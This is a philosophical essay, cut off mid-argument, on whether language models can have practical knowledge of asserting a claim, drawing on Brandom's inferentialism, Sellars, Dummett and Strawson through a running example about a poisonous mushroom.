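# Whether language models can have practical knowledge of what they do in asserting a claim

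## The question and the main argument

Philosophers of language have long asked what a person must know to understand a claim, beyond being able to repeat it. Some answer that part of this knowledge is practical. On their view, someone who understands a claim knows what she is doing when she makes it: what she commits herself to, what would justify her, and how the claim should affect what she does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences that look like claims, and they learned to do so mostly from text. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could have this practical knowledge or could only reproduce the way people who have it talk.

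Suppose two friends, Anna and Ben, are picking mushrooms. Anna holds one up, and Ben says, "This mushroom is poisonous." Ben is often wrong about mushrooms, so Anna photographs it and asks a chatbot, which replies with the same sentence. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) gives a similar example in which a man called Bob and a fictional program called BOT both answer a geography question correctly. He asks whether "know" means the same thing when we say that each of them knew the answer.

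Ben seems to know a good deal in making his claim. He knows that the mushroom can't go in the stew, that a bag-like cup at the base of the stem would support his claim, and that he owes Anna a reply if she asks how he can tell. If the mushroom turns out to be harmless, he will have to take the claim back. He also knows that he is now telling Anna something, and that she will probably believe him and put the mushroom down.

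The chatbot also does well on much of this. If Anna asks it about the stew, or about which features distinguish a poisonous species, it will give sensible answers, quite possibly better than Ben's. So if Ben has something the chatbot lacks, a short quiz about mushrooms won't reveal it.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model in the strict sense is a mathematical function. Its input is a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next:

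P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the string so far is "The death cap is very". The model's output might then look like this (the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| poisonous | 0.62 |
| dangerous | 0.20 |
| toxic | 0.09 |
| common | 0.03 |
| all other tokens together | 0.06 |

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these odds, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. This is called *sampling*. "Poisonous" would come up in about 62 draws out of 100 and "common" in about three, so the same question can get different answers.

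The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the numerical strengths of the connections in its neural network. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list, layer by layer, based on the other tokens. Engineers call these intermediate numbers *activations*.

Training sets the weights, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide it into two stages. In *pretraining*, the network processes a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. At each position, the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, computes a penalty, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token. With the invented numbers above, it is about 0.48 if the next word was "poisonous" and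 about 3.5 if it was "common". Nobody labels the sentences true or false at this stage, so the procedure treats a web page praising the flavour of death caps in the same way as a toxicology handbook.

Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on chosen examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its outputs, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models are also trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

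Even then the function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the simplest such program as two loops. The inner loop samples tokens until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the model's replies, giving the model the whole conversation so far each time. Developers can add features such as image input, web search, or control of a robot's arm.

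It matters which of these things the question is about. Shanahan thinks it misleading to say that the bare function has beliefs, because it is entirely passive, but he finds the word more appropriate the more the surrounding system can investigate things and change its behaviour in response. By this standard, the word suits Anna's chatbot slightly better than the bare function, because the chatbot can take in a photograph.

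### Proposition, assertion, understanding

Philosophers use the word "proposition" for the bearers of truth and falsity, the objects of belief and doubt, and the meanings of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* lists these uses and cites David Lewis's suspicion that the demands they place on the term may conflict. Its working definition is sufficient here. A proposition is something that different people can both believe or doubt, and it is a primary bearer of truth or falsity. If Ben says "This mushroom is poisonous" and a German hiker points at the same mushroom and says "Dieser Pilz ist giftig", they have expressed the same proposition in different sentences.

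Anna can use that proposition without asserting it. She can wonder about it, deny it, or say "If this mushroom is poisonous, we should throw out the whole basket", which leaves open whether it is. The logician Gottlob Frege drew this distinction between a content and the force with which someone utters it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* recounts that C. S. Peirce also insisted on separating a proposition from what one does with it.

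An *assertion* is the act of putting a proposition forward as true, where others may ask the speaker to answer for it. The definition needs the second condition because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an obsolete label on a bottle also presents something as true in a thin sense. With Ben's remark, unlike the label, Anna may ask "How do you know that?", and Ben then has to give his grounds, point to whoever told him, or withdraw the claim. Rival accounts leave answerability out of the definition and start from the belief that an assertion expresses, or from a rule such as "assert only what you know".

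To *understand* a proposition is to grasp how it represents the world. Someone who has only learned to pronounce a Finnish sentence from a card doesn't have that grasp. It is much harder to say what the grasp consists in. One natural idea is that understanding what someone said is simply knowing what she said. Longworth (2010), in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, sets out several alternatives to discourage philosophers from accepting this idea too quickly.

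### Practical knowledge and practical significance

The thought that understanding is partly practical covers two quite different kinds of knowledge.

*Inferential mastery* is the ability to tell in practice what follows from a claim, what would justify it and what it rules out. Ben shows this ability when he keeps the mushroom out of the stew, and he would show it again if he found the wrong sort of stem and dropped the claim. The American philosopher Robert Brandom has based a theory of meaning on this ability.

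*Agent's knowledge* is the knowledge a person has, without observing herself, of what she is intentionally doing. Ben, for example, knows that he is warning Anna without having to listen to his own voice. The idea comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

A person can have inferential mastery of a claim without much agent's knowledge of saying it, and the reverse is also possible. A mushroom expert who mumbles "this mushroom is poisonous" in her sleep has inferential mastery of the claim but, at that moment, no agent's knowledge of mumbling it. A four-year-old whose mother sends him to tell the others that the mushroom is poisonous knows that he is telling them something, but he may have little idea what follows from it except that they mustn't eat the mushroom.

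The *practical significance* of a claim, the difference that accepting it makes, also has more than one sense. In a weak sense, a claim has practical significance for a speaker if it guides what she goes on to say, infer and do. We can test this by changing the claim and seeing whether her later behaviour changes to match. Millière and Buckner describe a similar test for states inside a network. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

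In a strong sense, practical significance means that the speaker has something at stake. Ben will be eating from the same pot. If he is wrong, he may fall ill, lose a friend, or at least feel foolish. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn", and Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, develops the complaint into an argument. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, and this is a form of respect that listeners owe them in return. Almotahari argues that nobody owes a present-day model such respect, because it lacks the kind of vulnerability that would entitle it to any, and so it can't be a cooperative speaker.

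The weak and strong senses can each apply without the other. A smoker who sincerely says that cigarettes will kill him, and then lights another, has a great deal at stake in the claim, but it guides very little of what he does. In an automated warehouse, the entry "toxic" in a database may determine where every crate goes, though the database has nothing at stake.

### The sceptical argument

Doubts about whether language models understand what they produce take many forms. The form that turns on practical knowledge fits into four lines:

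1. Understanding a proposition requires practical knowledge of asserting it.
2. A statistical model learns only regularities in how words are used.
3. Such regularities never amount to practical knowledge.
4. So the model does not understand.

The conclusion follows only if "practical knowledge" means the same thing in (1) and (3). Someone might accept (1) because understanding seems to need inferential mastery, and accept (3) because a program seems to have no intentional acts of its own to know about, but (4) doesn't follow from those two thoughts. It follows only if there is a single kind of knowledge that understanding requires and that patterns of words can't supply. There are therefore two arguments, one about inferential mastery and one about agent's knowledge, and either could fail even if the other succeeds.

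Philosophers dispute every premise. Part of the appeal of (1) comes from Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning a game. Someone who can sort finished chess positions into wins and draws but doesn't know that players try to win is missing something about what winning is. Almotahari argues that, similarly, a speaker who doesn't know how a sentence's truth or falsity should govern whether to assert it doesn't understand what it is for the sentence to be true. Opponents of (1) reply that knowing what a sentence says is different from knowing how to make assertions with it. Some go further and deny that understanding a language requires any knowledge.

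The best-known support for (2) is Shanahan's 2022 paper, which argues that knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda is different from knowing that "Burundi" probably comes after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". The difference is easier to see with a nursery rhyme. A model may "know" that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

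Many readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so could never have beliefs. He has since rejected that reading and said he wishes he had phrased several sentences more carefully. Millière and Buckner call the inference behind it the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out post-training, which optimises a model for other things besides prediction, and it wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) raises a related problem with the word "just". A determined reductionist could say that the model doesn't even predict words and only crunches numbers. Anyone who finds that description too low-level has some reason for preferring "predicts the next word", and the same sort of reason may justify an even higher-level description.

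Even people who share a theory of meaning disagree about the third premise. If a word's meaning lies in its inferential connections with other words, then text is a rich source of evidence about meaning, and a model trained on enough of it could learn those connections. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made a similar argument in 2022, noting that "perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machines exist. Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether statistical correlations between tokens amount to such connections or only simulate them without their "normative force". A correlation concerns what people tend to say after "this mushroom is poisonous", whereas Ben's commitment concerns what he ought to say and do, even if most people in his place would do something else.

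*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) uses Brandom's theory to interpret language models but leaves open on what grounds a model could count as a rational agent. In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) approaches the third premise by asking whether a system can genuinely use language if nobody holds it responsible for what it produces.

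## Knowing what a claim commits one to

A record of what people usually say after "this mushroom is poisonous" doesn't show what obligations Ben has to Anna once he has said it. The fullest account of what he commits himself to comes from two philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh, Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) and his younger colleague Robert Brandom. Both are *inferentialists*, who hold that a claim gets its meaning from its place in reasoning: what follows from it, what would be a reason for it, and what it excludes.

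Most textbook theories of meaning begin instead with words standing for things. They use this to work out the situations in which a sentence is true, and then count an inference as good if its conclusion is true in every situation in which its premises are. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the opening chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom traces the reverse order of explanation back to Spinoza and Leibniz. That order starts with what is a reason for what, and then explains how words come to represent anything.

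Each account of meaning implies a different account of understanding. If meaning is a link between words and things, a person might know what the words in a claim refer to and still be bad at arguing from it. If meaning is instead a role in reasoning, understanding a claim is the same as being able to reason with it.

### Into language and out again

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars compares speaking to playing a game with positions on a board. A person who says or thinks "This mushroom has a brown cap" occupies one of these positions.

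Ben can reach that position by looking. He sees the cap and says that it's brown, without inferring it from anything else. Sellars calls this a *language-entry transition*, because it begins outside language and ends in it. From there Ben can go on to other positions. If this is a death cap, it's poisonous, and if it's poisonous, it isn't a chanterelle. Sellars reserves the word *move* for these inferences from sentence to sentence. Eventually Ben may arrive at "I shall leave this one here", and leave it. This is a *language-departure transition*, because it begins with a position in the game and ends in an action.

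A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. A librarian who has memorised a field guide may argue well about mushrooms but fail to recognise any in the woods. If a man said "It's poisonous, so I'll throw it away" and then cooked the mushroom every time, showing no surprise or regret, we would begin to doubt that he understood "poisonous". We don't doubt that a smoker who calls cigarettes deadly and then lights another understands "deadly", since he makes excuses and hides the packet from his children.

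Few of the moves from one claim to another are logic in the textbook sense. Brandom's examples include concluding that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh because Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton, and expecting thunder after seeing lightning. Sellars called these *material inferences*, because whether they are good depends on the meaning of words such as "west" and "lightning", not on logical words such as "if" and "not". He held that "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is complete as it stands, though a logician may say it leaves out the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet". Someone who accepts that it's raining but sees no reason to expect wet streets misunderstands "rain" or "wet" rather than "if".

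Brandom supports Sellars with a definition. An inference is good *because of its form* if it is good and stays good whatever we substitute for its non-logical words. "If it is raining, the streets are wet; it is raining; so the streets are wet" meets this definition, because it stays good whatever we put in place of "it is raining" and "the streets are wet". "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" does not, because it becomes a bad inference when we replace "raining" with "sunny". So we can pick out the formally valid inferences once we can tell good inferences from bad, but according to Brandom we cannot start from the formally valid inferences and work out which others are good.

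Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what his moves and transitions are. The complaint has some force for the entries. Suppose Ben's entry consisted in obeying the rule "When you see something brown, say 'brown'". To obey it, he would already have to recognise brown things as brown, which is the ability we wanted to explain. But if his entry is only a reflex, it's hard to see why the result should count as a position in a game. How Sellars avoids both problems depends on his answer to the wider question of how following a rule differs from behaving regularly.

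### The parrot and the thermostat

Colour words look like the hardest case for an inferentialist, because people mostly use "red" to report what they see, and seeing isn't inferring. So Brandom asks what separates a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things, or from a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature falls to 60 degrees.

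Reliability doesn't distinguish the person's report from the parrot's, since the parrot may see better than she does. Responding differently to different things isn't enough either, because iron does that when it rusts in wet air but not in dry. Brandom finds it easy but uninformative to say that the person is aware of what she reports, or understands it.

Sellars's own answer is that the parrot does nothing further with its remark "That's red". It doesn't treat the remark as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as a reason to say "That's coloured". Brandom, discussing the same parrot, describes the gap as one between *sentience* and *sapience*. The parrot is sentient and the thermostat isn't, but that difference doesn't matter for Sellars's purposes, because neither grasps reasons.

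It follows that nobody can have just one concept. To have the concept "red", one also needs some command of "green", "scarlet" or "coloured". A language also could not consist only of reports, because a report that could never serve as a premise would be only a noise the speaker reliably makes.

Brandom's parrot is a poor stand-in for a chatbot, although critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" since 2021. The parrot responds to what it perceives with words but can't draw inferences from them. A model that has processed only text is closer to the opposite, since it can make many inferential moves but can't perceive or act. Anna's chatbot, for example, will answer no if asked whether a scarlet ball could be green all over. It also accepts photographs, so it may have some form of perceptual entry into language as well. Anyone who denies that it has inferential mastery needs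 an argument that doesn't rest on the parrot's failings.

### What an assertion does

In *Asserting*, first published in 1983, Brandom (2019) describes the practice of asserting and considers a parrot that says "It's getting warmer" whenever the temperature rises above 80 degrees. According to Brandom, the parrot asserts nothing, because it can't tell a reason for its remark from a reason against it.

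On this account, an assertion entitles others to use a claim and obliges the speaker to justify it if someone challenges it. When Ben tells Anna that the mushroom is poisonous, she may repeat the claim to her sister and draw conclusions from it. If her sister asks how she knows, Anna may answer "Ben told me" and refer the question to him. Ben doesn't have to justify the claim until someone raises a specific doubt, because assertions are treated as acceptable by default.

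The licence depends on the duty, so if Ben can't meet a reasonable challenge, others may no longer rely on his word, and Anna has to find her own grounds for the claim or stop repeating it. When a character in a play announces that the castle is on fire, the licence extends to the other characters, who may run, but not to the audience.

Brandom calls the two statuses *commitment*, which is what a speaker has become answerable for, and *entitlement*, which is her right to it. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as a man who blurts out a guess may be. According to Brandom (2018), understanding an utterance is knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it. Anna has to know these things about Ben's remark to understand it, just as Ben does.

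Such a theory naturally starts with whole claims rather than single words. Brandom reads Kant as holding that a judgement is the smallest thing for which a thinker can take responsibility. If Ben says only "mushroom", he has made no claim that Anna could ask him to defend.

Other philosophers agree that assertion commits the speaker but disagree about what the commitment is. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* explains it as an obligation to ensure that what one says is true, and argues that this is better than Brandom's view, in which speakers justify assertions with further assertions. The two views differ if Ben has excellent reasons for his claim but the mushroom is harmless. He has fulfilled the duty to justify what he said, but he hasn't ensured that it is true.

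Brandom compares commitment with obligation and entitlement with permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right. The two pairs differ in at least one obvious way. In standard logics of obligation, whatever one must do one may do, but someone who blurts out a guess is committed to something he isn't entitled to. So we can't simply borrow the logic of duties and permissions to explain the distinction between commitment and entitlement, though the distinction is clear enough from examples.

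### What a claim rules out

*Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom's main book, adds the notion of *incompatibility*. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. A person can still commit herself to both, as people do when they contradict themselves, but she can't be entitled to both.

From this Brandom gets a definition of entailment that doesn't mention truth. Write Inc(p) for the set of all claims incompatible with p. Then

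p entails q if and only if Inc(q) ⊆ Inc(p).

p entails q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. We can check this with six claims about a ball that has one colour all over (or none): that it is scarlet, crimson, red, green, coloured or colourless.

| Claim about the ball | Claims on the list that are incompatible with it |
|---|---|
| scarlet | crimson, green, colourless |
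| red | green, colourless |
| coloured | colourless |

Everything in the row for "red" also appears in the row for "scarlet", so "scarlet" entails "red". "Red" doesn't entail "scarlet", because "crimson" is incompatible with "scarlet" but compatible with "red". By the same test, "red" entails "coloured" but not the reverse, since a coloured ball may be green.

The definition works only if the list is rich enough. If we cross out "crimson", the rows for "scarlet" and "red" become identical, and the definition wrongly implies that every red ball is scarlet. So by this test, a speaker with very few colour words would have a different concept of red from ours, which fits Brandom's point that no one can have one concept without having others.

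The definition also distinguishes proof from evidence. A bag-like cup at the base of the stem is evidence that a mushroom is poisonous, because death caps have one, but it doesn't entail that the mushroom is poisonous. "This mushroom is harmless" is incompatible with "This mushroom is poisonous" but compatible with "This mushroom has a cup", since Caesar's mushroom has a cup and is edible. Brandom would say that Ben's observation of a cup may *entitle* him to the claim that the mushroom is poisonous without *committing* him to it. If Ben had said "This is a death cap", he would also have been committed to the claim that it is poisonous.

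Brandom uses the same tool, in the last chapter of *Articulating Reasons*, to answer a worry about all theories that explain meaning by what a speaker may assert. Such theories seem to run together two claims that Ben could make on exactly the same grounds:

- "This mushroom is poisonous."
- "I am entitled to claim that this mushroom is poisonous."

"This mushroom is poisonous" and "Ben is entitled to claim that this mushroom is poisonous" do not entail each other, even though Ben would assert both or neither. If he has never come across the mushroom or heard of it, he is not entitled to the claim, but the mushroom could still be poisonous. If the mushroom is harmless, the claim is false, but Ben could still have had good reason to think it was poisonous.

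### Four turns over one mushroom

Each speaker keeps track of what she and everyone else are committed and entitled to. Brandom calls this *scorekeeping*. There is no official score. Anna and Ben each keep their own, and the two may differ.

Suppose that Ben says the mushroom is poisonous and Anna, who remembers last autumn, asks how he can tell. He points to a cup at the base of the stem. Anna accepts this. Then Ben tugs at the cup and it comes away in his fingers, because it is a dead leaf. He takes back what he said. Here is the score as Anna keeps it, after each turn:

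| Turn | Ben | Anna | What Ben is now to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assertion:** "This mushroom is poisonous." | Committed to the claim, and entitled to it by default | Not committed; may rely on Ben's word | Keep the mushroom out of the stew; answer if someone asks |
| **Challenge:** "How can you tell?" | Still committed; his entitlement is in question | Not committed; should wait before relying on Ben | Give a reason, name someone who told him, or withdraw |
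| **Justification:** "It has a cup at the base." | Committed to the poison and the cup, and entitled to both | Accepts both claims, partly on Ben's authority | Keep the mushroom out of the stew; defend the claim about the cup if asked |
| **Withdrawal:** "That's only a leaf. I take it back." | No longer committed to the poison or the cup | Has lost her grounds for both, unless she has others | Stop saying that it's poisonous; correct anyone he told |

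Ben remains committed to his claim after the challenge. If he walked off at that point, Anna could fairly complain that he had made a claim and refused to back it up. But the challenge does suspend the licence, because Ben's claim can entitle others only if he is entitled to it himself.

Ben justifies one claim by making another, which Anna can challenge in turn, and Brandom sets no point in advance at which such questions must stop. Here they stop because of a tug and a look. Ben sees a leaf where he had seen a cup, and this language-entry transition makes him give up a premise.

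At the third turn, Anna could also have granted that Ben was entitled to his claim without accepting it. If she knew about Caesar's mushroom, she might have thought his reason was respectable but not good enough for her. In Brandom's example, someone facing a mirror says that there is a candle in front of him, and what he can see entitles him to say so. An onlooker who knows about the mirror grants that he is entitled to the claim but won't repeat it. This is how Brandom distinguishes, in *Asserting*, between taking a claim to be justified and taking it to be true. Taking a claim to be true means being prepared to assert it, and what follows from it, oneself.

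That paper lists four kinds of move in the game: making an assertion, demanding a justification, deferring to someone else, and recognising a claim as justified. It doesn't list withdrawal, which *Making It Explicit* includes under the name "disavowal". The game would be strange without it, because a speaker could lose her right to a claim and have no way to withdraw it.

The last column concerns what the claim gives Ben reason to do. His remark gives him reason to keep the mushroom out of the stew, and Brandom treats the step from "It's poisonous" to "I shall keep it out of the stew" as another material inference. Many philosophers would say that this step needs a further premise about what Ben wants, such as "I want nobody to fall ill". They might point out that a poisoner could start from the same claim and decide to put the mushroom in. Brandom replies that the sentence about wanting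 makes explicit which pattern of practical inference Ben accepts, much as "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" makes explicit an inference that was already good. The poisoner accepts a different pattern. So the claim has no practical consequences by itself. What it requires Ben to do depends on what else he is committed to, as do its theoretical consequences.

When Ben takes back "This mushroom is poisonous", he doesn't claim that it is harmless. He still shouldn't cook it, because neither he nor Anna is entitled to say that it is safe. Before he withdrew the claim, his reason was that he had committed himself to the mushroom being poisonous.

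### A kind of know-how

Ben could play all four turns well without being able to state any rule of the game. Brandom calls grasp of a concept "a kind of know-how", by which he means an ability to tell good inferences from bad ones. Ben shows this ability by accepting, objecting and withdrawing at the right moments, as a person shows that she can ride a bicycle by riding one.

Brandom alludes to an argument that some of this knowledge must be practical, using a story by Lewis Carroll. A Tortoise accepts one statement, and accepts that if it's true then a second is true, but won't accept the second. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if he accepts both of those then he must accept the conclusion. The Tortoise grants it but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on forever. Accepting more premises doesn't help, because at some point a reasoner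 has to act by drawing the conclusion. Similarly, if Ben's grasp of "poisonous" consisted entirely of sentences he accepted about poison, we would still have to ask how he knew what to do with them.

This shows that reasoners need some practical ability to infer, but not that each concept comes with its own part of that ability, or that a person who lacked the part for "poisonous" couldn't understand the word. Opponents of the first premise think such a person could understand it.

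The ability comes in degrees, and nobody has it completely. Ben's claim commits him to things he has never considered, such as that Anna shouldn't feed the mushroom to her neighbour's pig, assuming that what poisons people also poisons pigs. Brandom therefore distinguishes the claims a speaker is prepared to make from the larger set of claims others may hold him to. He requires a "threshold mastery" before anyone counts as a player, and compares this to how adults gradually give children responsibility. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, and it probably varies with the claim and what depends on it.

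A person can also have the know-how and use it to deceive. A skilled liar prepares the evidence because he knows what would count for and against his story.

### When two people draw different conclusions

Ben believes that poisonous mushrooms are dangerous to touch, so from "This mushroom is poisonous" he infers that Anna should wash her hands. Anna has read that handling a death cap is safe, so she doesn't infer this. If the meaning of "poisonous" is its role in reasoning, and the two of them reason differently with it, they seem to mean different things by it. But then when Ben says "It's poisonous" and Anna says "No, it isn't", they don't disagree, because she is denying a different claim from the one he made.

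The problem extends further, because what a person infers from a claim depends on everything else she believes. No two people believe all the same things, so perhaps no two people ever mean the same thing by a claim. This is the objection from *holism*, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed for years. Brandom saw the difficulty early. In a note in *Asserting*, he admits that he assumes a community whose members accept the same inferences, and that the real world is more complicated. He cites W. V. Quine's point that the inferences one accepts depend on the other sentences one is prepared to assert.

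Part of the answer is that mastery needn't be complete. Brandom requires a speaker to master "at least some" of a concept's inferential connections, and Anna and Ben share many of them. For example, both would keep the mushroom out of the stew and away from the dog. This explains how each can count as competent, but not how they can share a meaning, because two people could each master entirely different connections.

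A better answer distinguishes what Ben infers from what he is committed to. He has used a public word, so he can't decide for himself what follows from it. If handling poisonous mushrooms is safe, then his inference about washing hands is a mistake and not part of what his claim means. Anna and Ben are then bound by the same standards but differ in how well they know them. This answer depends on what sets the standards. In 1983 Brandom said that a justification is whatever the community treats as one, which makes it hard to see how a whole village could be wrong about a mushroom. In his later work he wanted a standard that goes beyond what anyone, or even everyone, accepts.

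In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom also gives up the idea that communication requires two people to have the same thing in their heads. Instead, each must be able to use the other's claims as premises. To do this, Anna has to track both what follows from Ben's words together with his other beliefs and what follows from them together with her own. Brandom's example is a healer who says that drinking a liquor made from the bark of a certain tree prevents malaria. A visitor may not know how to use this claim. Once she learns that the liquor contains quinine, she can say that he claims *of quinine* that it prevents malaria. The healer wouldn't put it that way and may never have heard the word. The restatement leaves him responsible for the claim and connects it to things the visitor already knows how to reason about.

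This works well for the words that pick out what a claim is about. Anna and Ben can have very different beliefs about a mushroom and still trade information about it, as long as each can tell which mushroom the other means. It is less convincing for words like "poisonous". To restate Ben's claim about the mushroom in her own terms, Anna has to find a word of her own that plays roughly the same role as his, and if all his inferences with "poisonous" differed from hers, she would have no basis for choosing one.

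Sellars's entries and departures help limit that danger. Both friends hesitate at the sight of the same cup and put the same mushroom aside, so Anna has some evidence of what Ben means by his word that doesn't come from his other words. That evidence is incomplete, since Ben may also hesitate over mushrooms that Anna would happily eat. But conversation seems to need only enough agreement in what people notice, infer and do for a disagreement about washing hands to show up as a disagreement about poison.

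## Does understanding a proposition require this mastery?

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that nobody could understand a proposition such as "This mushroom is poisonous" without practical knowledge of asserting it. This is stronger than the claim that most people who understand the proposition can also say it, defend it and act on it. A philosopher could accept everything Brandom says about asserting and still reply that understanding comes first, and that asserting is just one thing people then do with what they understand.

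### Why nobody can try to speak Spanish

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett tied understanding closely to speaking in a 1978 lecture, "What Do I Know When I Know a Language?" (published in French as *Que connaît-on lorsqu'on connaît un langage?*, 2009). He used a joke from a P. G. Wodehouse novel in which someone asks a character whether they speak Spanish, and the character doesn't know because they have never tried.

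The same answer about swimming would be odd but not absurd. Most people need lessons, but someone who fell into a lake might happen to make the right movements the first time. She wouldn't need to know what she was doing, or even that she was swimming. If someone who had never learned Spanish got off a plane in Madrid and began speaking it, we would call it magic. If she heard the words coming out of her mouth with no idea what they meant, Dummett would say that she could speak Spanish but didn't know the language.

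His explanation is that a non-swimmer already knows what swimming is. She can tell whether someone else is doing it, so she has something to aim at. But a person with no Spanish doesn't know what speaking Spanish is. She couldn't say for certain whether the couple at the next table were speaking it, so she can't try to speak it herself.

Some philosophers doubt that this makes the ability to speak anything more than know-how. *Swimming and Speaking Spanish* replies to Dummett that knowledge of a language is practical knowledge, and that speakers don't need access to a theory of it. Sato (2012), in *An Ability to Speak A Language as Knowledge*, is more sympathetic to Dummett but finds it unclear why an ability should count as knowledge if we can't try to exercise it without already having it. He addresses this by defining know-how in terms of learning from experience.

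The bigger problem for the first premise is that Dummett argues in the opposite direction. He shows that a person can't really speak a language without understanding it, whereas the premise says that she can't understand it without being able to speak it, or something close to that. He does say that there is no gap between knowing what it is to speak Spanish and knowing how to speak it. But he immediately makes an exception for psychological inhibition and similar cases, and an opponent of the premise will ask how far that exception extends.

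Another of Dummett's arguments does bear on whether understanding requires this mastery. Many philosophers before Frege thought of language as a code for thoughts, so that understanding a word meant linking it to a concept. Dummett compares this with knowing a second language by translating it into one's first. He thinks the comparison fails because translating doesn't require understanding. He imagines a cleverly programmed computer that translates between two languages and understands neither. So we still have to explain how a person understands her *first* language. Saying that the word "square" brings an image to her mind doesn't help, because we would then have to explain what makes it an image of squareness.

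Dummett (1978), in *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje*, the Spanish version of the lecture, concludes that we must explain a person's understanding of a language by her ability to speak it. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that understanding has to consist partly in being able to do something with words. If she sorts the square tiles from the rest whenever someone says "square", she has linked the word to the concept without saying anything.

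### A rational activity

Dummett thought speaking was more than a knack. He places speakers between a person following a recipe, who can state each step, and a cyclist, who may be unable to say how she stays upright. He imagines someone who learns chess only by having others correct her illegal moves. She has never heard a rule, but she would agree if told that only the knight may jump over other pieces. Dummett calls this *implicit knowledge*. She shows it partly in what she does and partly in her readiness to recognise a correct statement of the rules.

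He contrasts her with a Martian who watches people play chess without realising that they are rational or that they are playing a game. After enough tests, the Martian may be able to predict every move. The Martian would then know far more than anyone needs to play, but would have no idea what a legal move is or what it is to win.

In the same way, according to Dummett, a list of the causes of people's utterances would omit what makes those utterances speech. He calls speech the rational activity par excellence, meaning that people do it for reasons, and that a listener must be able to distinguish a speaker's reasons for saying something from what her words mean. *Reason and Language* (Heck 2006) develops this idea with an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. In a letter recommending a student, a professor writes only that the student is punctual and has excellent handwriting. The readers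 conclude that the professor thinks little of the student, though he doesn't write this. They reach that conclusion by asking why he chose to write only what he did, which makes sense to ask only if he wrote it for a reason.

This describes speakers well. But the student's mother may find the letter on a desk and understand that it says her son is punctual without wondering why the professor wrote it.

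### From meaning back to assertion

In his 1969 inaugural lecture at Oxford, P. F. Strawson argued that explanations of meaning always lead back to assertion and belief. Rumfitt (2024) sets out and criticises this argument in *Meaning and Speech Acts*.

Strawson accepts that to know the meaning of "This mushroom is poisonous" is to know under what conditions someone who utters it says something true. But he thinks we still need to explain what it is to say something true. He says a person puts forward a true proposition if things are as anyone who believed it would believe them to be. So the explanation has to mention belief and the assertions that express it. Strawson thinks even suppositions depend on assertion. If Ben says "Suppose it's poisonous", we identify what he is supposing by asking what he would have stated if he had asserted it.

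Rumfitt objects to the account of assertion behind this. On Strawson's account, to tell someone something is, roughly, to intend her to think that one believes it. Rumfitt considers one of the Birmingham Six, the Irishmen arrested over the 1974 pub bombings, who says under interrogation that he played no part in planting the bombs. He soon sees that he has no chance of convincing the police that he even believes this. Since people can't intend what they see no chance of achieving, he doesn't intend the police to think he believes it, but he has certainly told them. Rumfitt concludes that to tell someone something is to offer her one's assurance that it is true. So we need the notion of truth to explain telling, and can't then use telling to explain truth.

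Even if Strawson is right about what it is for sentences to have meaning at all, it doesn't follow that everyone who understands a sentence can assert it. Perhaps no sentence would mean anything if nobody ever asserted anything. Similarly, there would be no prices if nobody ever bought anything, but a prisoner who can't buy anything can still understand a price tag.

### Content without assertion

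The opposing view starts from Frege's distinction between content, which he called *sense*, and force. In Dummett's example, "They have a daughter", "Do they have a daughter?" and "If only they had a daughter!" differ in force but have the same sense.

Frege identified grasping the sense of a sentence with knowing its *truth conditions*, or how things would have to be for it to be true. On this view, Anna understands "This mushroom is poisonous" if she knows what the mushroom would have to be like for the sentence to be true. She can then assert it, doubt it or hope that it's false, but these are further uses of a content she has already grasped. McGinn remarks in *Is Language a Practical Capacity?* that a thought, as Frege conceives of it, has no essential relation to the actual use of language.

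Suppose Ben says, "If the mushroom is poisonous, we should leave it." Anna then finds its picture in her field guide, and they reason as follows:

1. If the mushroom is poisonous, we should leave it.
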